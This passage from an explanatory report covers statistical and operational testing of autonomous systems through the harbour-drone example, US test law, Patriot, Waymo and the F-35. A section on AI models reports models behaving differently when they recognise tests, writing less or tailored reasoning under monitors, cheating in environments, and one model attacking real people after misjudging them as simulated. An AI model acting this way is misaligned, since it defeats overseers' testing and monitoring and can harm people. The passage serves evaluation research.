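The estimate is rough because it rests on only four such types, and the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 in 100,000. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts behaviour. If the team splits standoffs by which drones took part, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. In the triage example, reviewers watched only 200 of the 97,300 unflagged runs, so they would miss new types among the rest, and the estimate would apply only to behaviour that the checks can detect.

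The estimate holds only for one simulator and one way of choosing runs. If the team adds gusts to the simulator or changes how it draws arrival times, the team must start counting again. An adaptive search violates the estimate's assumptions more seriously, because each run depends on earlier ones. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls for new statistical methods for cases where the current assumptions fail.

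### When to stop

| The team stops when | What it can then claim | How this can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches a coverage target | It tried every combination on its list | Coverage gives no failure rate |
| New findings dry up | More runs of the same kind will probably find little | The search may be stuck |
| It meets a risk bound | Failures are rarer than a stated limit | The simulator or distribution may be wrong |
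| The budget runs out | Whatever the other measures support by then | Running out of money can look like being finished |

Combination coverage is a sensible minimum, but reaching it is not enough reason to stop testing. The harbour team could cover every three-way combination of its 20 factors in 127 runs. Even if those runs were a random sample and none failed, they would only put an upper bound of about 1 in 42 on the failure rate.

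A falling rate of discovery is better for deciding whether to continue in the same way. In the *STADS* example, a new path took 1.5 minutes to find after 12 hours of fuzzing and would take about 15 minutes after 24 hours. When discovery slows this much, the team should usually change the simulator, the factors or the search before concluding there is nothing left to find.

A risk bound is the only one of the four that relates directly to how safe the drones need to be. *Assurances in Software Testing* suggests that certifiers set thresholds for acceptable residual risk, and that certificates include the conditions under which their guarantees hold. The team should choose the threshold and the number of runs before seeing any results. EUROCONTROL ran its safety simulations until the differences were statistically significant or resources ran out, which is practical but makes false findings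 more likely. If analysts check two identical systems for a difference after each of ten equal batches, using the usual 5 per cent threshold, they will find one about 19 per cent of the time. This is less of a concern for the many EUROCONTROL results that had more than 99 per cent confidence.

At some point, more runs stop reducing the real uncertainty. If one real mission in 10,000 fails for a reason that the simulator leaves out, going from 300,000 clean runs to three million will improve the calculated bound tenfold without making the drones any safer. Similarly, engineers tested ACAS Xa's decision logic on the equivalent of billions of flight hours, but its tracking of other aircraft on only tens of thousands. Two recent TCAS faults had been in tracking and related functions, and had taken more than a year to detect and correct. The harbour team would do better to spend its next month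 on matched flights than on another ten million runs.

If the money runs out first, the team should report the bound it reached. With 60,000 clean runs, the bound is 1 in 20,000. Whoever is responsible for safety on the quay can then pay for more runs, limit the drones to fewer missions or keep them out of service.

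## What operational testing shows that simulation does not

The harbour team's bound of 1 in 20,000 applies to simulated drones, so the real ones still need to be flown. In an operational test, ordinary operators would run all four from the quay through normal working days. The drones would encounter real wind, gulls and radio traffic without anyone having to model them.

Operational testing covers far fewer situations than simulation but represents them more accurately. Suppose the drones have two unknown faults. The first comes from air currents that the simulator leaves out, and it spoils one real mission in 50. The second needs a rare mix of late messages and low batteries, which the simulator does represent, and it spoils one mission in 10,000. In 300,000 simulated runs, the team should see the second fault about 30 times and never see the first. In 30 live missions, it has a 45 per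 cent chance of seeing the first fault and a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing the second.

The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) holds that simulation is no substitute for operational testing, but describes how it can help testers design live trials and evaluate the results. That advice predates learned components but, if anything, applies more strongly to them, because nobody can list in advance everything that makes them fail.

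### Whether US law accepts simulation alone

U.S. law accepts simulation only as part of the evidence for major weapons. Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* bars a major weapons programme from going beyond low-rate initial production (the first small batches) until it has completed initial operational testing. Under subsection (h), an assessment "based exclusively on" computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as operational testing.

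The word "exclusively" allows wide discretion, since the section sets no minimum share for live trials. In practice, much depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E). The director approves the test plan in writing and decides how many systems the programme must buy for testing, then reports to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. The contractor's employees may not take part in the tests, except in jobs they would also do in combat.

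The rule covers only major programmes, so a cheap drone may reach troops without this test. Section 218 of Public Law 119-60, enacted on December 18, 2025 (reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*), also exempts programmes on an "alternative test and evaluation pathway" from initial operational testing. The pathway covers programmes that the Secretary of Defense designates, along with software and certain hardware programmes begun since the law took effect. Many future autonomous systems could qualify.

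Congress has dropped the requirement for a distinct operational test for these programmes, and the test director can no longer insist on a particular test plan or on approving one beforehand. But Congress hasn't declared simulation sufficient, since the programmes still have to collect raw data from tests and operations, and the director has unrestricted access to it. The law gave the department until mid-June 2026 to issue guidance. The amount of live testing for new autonomous systems will depend heavily on that guidance and on how each service applies it.

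### Patriot and friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that can automatically shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Friendly aircraft were the targets in 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements.

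The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, investigated from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is classified. According to SpaceNews's account of the public summary, the batteries had too much autonomy, and their crews should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The equipment for telling friend from enemy performed poorly, and the batteries could not combine their radar data with data from other battlefield sensors.

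The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado shows how such problems combine. Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal wasn't working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

Tests had left out, among other things, the scale of combat. In live firings, a battery faces a few targets, whereas coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting. If one sortie in 20,000 ends in a shootdown, a test with 100 friendly flights has a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a shootdown. Even after the war, testers needed simulators connected to real Patriot hardware to test a whole battalion against realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

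Human behaviour was also missing, and neither kind of test captures it easily. Simulated traffic could have shown how often the computer misclassified a friendly aircraft, but not whether a tired crew would overrule it. Hawley (2017), who led the Army's work on the vigilance of Patriot crews after the shootdowns, draws lessons from them about the roles of people and machines. A crew that watches an automatic system get nearly everything right has little practice in overruling it. An operational test may miss this problem too, because the crew has just been briefed, knows it is being watched and is there for only a week.

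More testing might not have prevented the deaths, though. If the people responsible already knew about the underlying problem, more runs would only have confirmed it. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as calling the problem "not exactly a surprise". The board was puzzled that it "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix".

### Waymo's school buses and dead traffic lights

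Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had reported more than ten billion simulated miles by 2020. Five years later, its cars were driving past stopped school buses. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, a Reuters story in Claims Journal (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations.

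Waymo filed a recall in December 2025 and told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that it had finished updating the software on November 17. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had found happened after that date. The inquiry will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the inquiry isn't a finding against Waymo, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

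The simulations probably included school buses. The defect could make a car drive past a bus after first slowing or stopping for it, so the car had usually reacted to something. The simulations may have left out a timing factor, such as how long the bus waits with its lights flashing after the last child has crossed. The problem may also have been the test oracle. If a simulated run passes whenever the car hits nobody, then a run in which the car stops, detects no child and drives on past the flashing lights will always pass, and even ten billion simulated miles would not reveal the defect.

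The incidents after the repair are worrying, but their number alone doesn't show that the repair failed. If the repair halved the rate of violations per bus but the fleet then met four times as many buses, violations would still double. Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars, so incident counts will become even less informative unless someone also records how many buses the cars meet.

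The traffic-light case was mainly a problem of scale. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. The power cut led to so many requests that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The cars still crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day.

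A simulation of one car at one traffic light that has lost power would show nothing wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day the fleet sends five a minute, and each is answered within seconds. If the fleet sends 60 a minute during a power cut, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach a worker. A simulation campaign could find this without an accurate camera model or realistic graphics if it included the whole fleet and a limited number of remote workers. A small operational test would miss it, because few operators would switch off a city's traffic lights for a test.

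### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

Open-air ranges lacked the newest air defences and could not reproduce modern threats in the numbers that the F-35 fighter's test missions needed. In its report for 2020, DOT&E explains that the F-35 Joint Simulation Environment was for these missions. The simulator puts real pilots in simulated cockpits that run the aircraft's own software.

At the end of September 2020, the F-35's initial operational test still needed two missile firings and 64 missions in a simulator that wasn't ready. According to a later DOT&E report, its schedule had slipped repeatedly since 2015, and the team still had to compare the simulator with flight-test data, both part by part and as a whole, before the missions could count as evidence. Pilots flew the 64 missions in September 2023. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* records that the programme certified the simulator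 as ready with 65 known deficiencies, which it planned to correct before and during the simulator's next use.

The F-35's test combined simulation with open-air flights and live missile firings. DOT&E published the final report in February 2024, and it supported the decision on full-rate production the following month. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft. Testers had no better way to examine these missions, but the evidence came far too late to influence the design of those aircraft much.

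Model error is the main risk in results like these, because testers could not stage matched flights in the conditions they wanted the simulator to cover. Even with a perfect simulator, if none of 64 random missions had failed, the failure rate could still be as high as 4.6 per cent.

### AI models that recognise a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently, which would make even a perfectly accurate simulation misleading. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that several properties people rely on to monitor AI agents are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

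In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching.

The 96 per cent figure counts every run in which the model considered the possibility that it was in a test, whether or not it concluded that it was or changed what it did. When asked directly, though, models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.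 The newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors.

Smaller models often rely on superficial cues. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 37 open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) scored 71 per cent on the same measure. When the researchers separated exam-like formatting from the purpose of the text, the best score fell to 62 per cent and some models dropped to chance. Those models had wrongly learned to treat the formatting as a sign of being tested.

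There is less evidence about how recognition changes behaviour, and it doesn't all point the same way:

- **Better behaviour in a test.** In one environment that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, this fell to 7 per cent. For Fable 5.1 the same line made little difference, 57 against 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative.
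- **Worse behaviour in a test.** Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured did, and a false description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one.
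- **Similar effects from opposite cues.** Nayan and colleagues asked 35 open-weight models for harmful help, and on average the models complied 18 per cent of the time. This fell to 13 per cent when the request mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12 per cent when it described the situation as real.

Testers therefore can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The size of the effect is unclear even for well-studied models. Anthropic's audit tools detected test awareness shaping a choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

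Models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real. This seems right because, unlike mistaking a test for reality, mistaking reality for a test can hurt somebody.

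For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to an operational test is a limited release to real users with real files and deadlines. Testers can then compare similar decisions from tests and from real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If an agent ignores a restriction 5 per cent of the time in tests and 10 per cent in real use, testers need about 430 decisions from each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

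### What thirty live trials can show

Thirty live missions without a failure exclude, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 9.5 per cent (the exact form of the rule of three). Drones that fail one mission in 20 have a 21 per cent chance of completing all 30 without a failure, and drones that fail one in 100 have a 74 per cent chance. Excluding failure rates above 1 per cent at the same confidence takes 299 missions without a failure.

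That bound also requires the operational tests to be a random sample of future service, which they rarely are. If the harbour team flies its 30 missions during three weeks in June with its two best operators, it learns nothing about how the system performs in ice and very little about how it performs with a new operator.

Live trials can't include the most dangerous cases either, such as the harbour drones competing for the pad when their batteries are nearly empty. Testers stage a milder version with a dummy, a safety pilot or a spare battery, and each of these changes the situation. If a safety pilot takes over one second before an apparent crash, for example, nobody learns whether the software would have recovered. So operational tests have a reality gap too, though usually a much smaller one than a simulator's.

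### Choosing the live trials

With so few missions, the harbour team should fly some of them where the simulator predicts a performance boundary. Suppose the simulator predicts that drones complete 90 per cent of landings in a crosswind of 11 metres per second, but one engineer suspects the real figure is only 30 per cent. A failed landing in that wind is seven times as likely if the engineer is right as if the simulator is, and two failures in a row are 49 times as likely. At five metres per second, both predict that nearly every landing will succeed, so a success there would not show which is right.

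The team should place trials on both sides of the predicted boundary and well apart, because the underwater vehicle's trials at Keyport showed that real boundaries can shift. Writing down the simulator's prediction before each flight also helps, because otherwise the team can always find a setting afterwards that makes the simulation match what happened.

As with its accurate simulator runs, the team should also keep some missions for conditions drawn at random, here from the harbour's real schedule and weather, to catch errors that nobody suspects. The chance of seeing at least one failure depends on how many missions the error spoils:

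| Share of missions the error spoils | 6 random trials | 12 random trials | 30 random trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 22% | 45% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 96% |
| 20% | 74% | 93% | 99.9% |

The team can do better by comparing measurements as well as outcomes. Suppose the simulator predicts that a landing uses 12 per cent of a drone's charge on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If 12 real landings use 15 per cent on average, the difference is about three and a half standard errors. A difference that large would rarely occur by chance, so something in the simulator is probably wrong, even though every drone landed safely.

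Some randomly drawn missions will be too dangerous to fly. The team should record each one and fly the nearest safe version. If it just draws again without recording the rejected mission, the missions it flies will all come from easy conditions and will no longer be a random sample.

A reasonable split of 30 missions might be 12 at predicted boundaries, 12 at random and six in reserve to follow up surprises. Twelve random missions without a failure exclude only failure rates above 22 per cent, whereas 30 would exclude those above 9.5 per cent. The boundary missions can't tighten the bound, because the team chose them for being difficult. But both bounds are far too high for what the drones need, so it makes sense to accept the weaker one and use the live missions to check whether the simulator can be trusted. The evidence for a low failure rate then has to come from the corrected simulator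 and from service.

### Monitoring in service

At ten missions a day, the harbour drones would complete 300 in their first month. If none failed, the failure rate would probably be below 1 per cent, a much stronger result than any affordable operational test could give. But if the true rate were 5 per cent, there would be about 15 failures that month, with people on the quay below. So the team should begin with tight limits, such as two drones at a time in light wind, with an operator ready to take over. It can relax one limit at a time as the drones complete more missions without failure. It should set the rules for relaxing and tightening the limits before service begins, because there will be pressure to explain failures away once the drones are earning money.

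Monitoring should record early signs of trouble as well as failures. These include landings that use far more charge than the simulator predicts, operator interventions, and conditions the team hadn't listed. After an incident, the team can replay the recorded conditions in the simulator. If the failure recurs, the campaign could have found it but probably didn't test the right conditions. If it doesn't recur, the simulator is probably missing something, and the team may need to repeat some older simulations.

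People outside the company should be able to report problems too. The school districts' records and a video from Atlanta revealed Waymo's violations. Outside reports are useful because a company's software can't report a violation it doesn't recognise, and school districts have good reason to watch their own buses.

Monitors also need to count both opportunities and incidents. Suppose a car passes one stopped school bus in 500 before a repair. If it then meets 1,500 stopped buses without passing any, the repair has very probably helped. After only 200 it is too early to tell, because the unrepaired car would meet that many without a violation about two times in three. As in simulation, the count restarts after any relevant software update.

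Monitoring an AI agent often means having a second AI model read its actions and written reasoning. AISI found that this kind of oversight is getting harder. If agents write down less of their reasoning, or tailor it to the monitor they expect, monitoring in service will catch less, and developers will have to rely more on restricting what agents can do.

### The dispute over test capacity

Live trials and monitoring need aircraft, ranges and analysts, and the Pentagon is short of some of these. DOT&E forecasts that there will be too few F-35 test aircraft to fly dedicated operational tests in representative formations. Making up for this with more simulation would be difficult, because the simulator depends on extra copies of the F-35's onboard systems and the programme had contracted for only one more after the next software release, which DOT&E considers unacceptable.

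The sharpest dispute is over the size of DOT&E itself. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139* summarises the law as requiring the director to have enough staff, but people can disagree about how many that is.

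Hegseth's argument has some merit, because DOT&E's analysts repeat part of the work of the military services' own test agencies, which carry out most of the tests. But the services also want the weapons they are testing. The history of Patriot suggests that someone outside the programme has to keep asking about a known fault until it is repaired, and that job is redundant only if the services do it themselves.

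Seven months after the cuts, Congress created the alternative pathway. The director no longer approves test plans for the programmes it covers, which saves the smaller office some work. But for the covered programmes that the office oversees, the director must now evaluate data from every phase, judge whether each programme team is learning fast enough from its tests, and identify weak test strategies. For autonomous systems that change every few weeks, this could easily take more analysts than reviewing one large test at the end. A separate provision of the same law sets up a digital test environment and a pilot programme for using commercial software to speed up testing, which may save some labour.

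It is too early to tell from results whether the cuts did harm, because faults that testers miss can take years to appear in service. The department must report to Congress on the pathway by December 2028, including whether it speeds up delivery and improves performance, but the law doesn't require the department to count the faults that reached troops.
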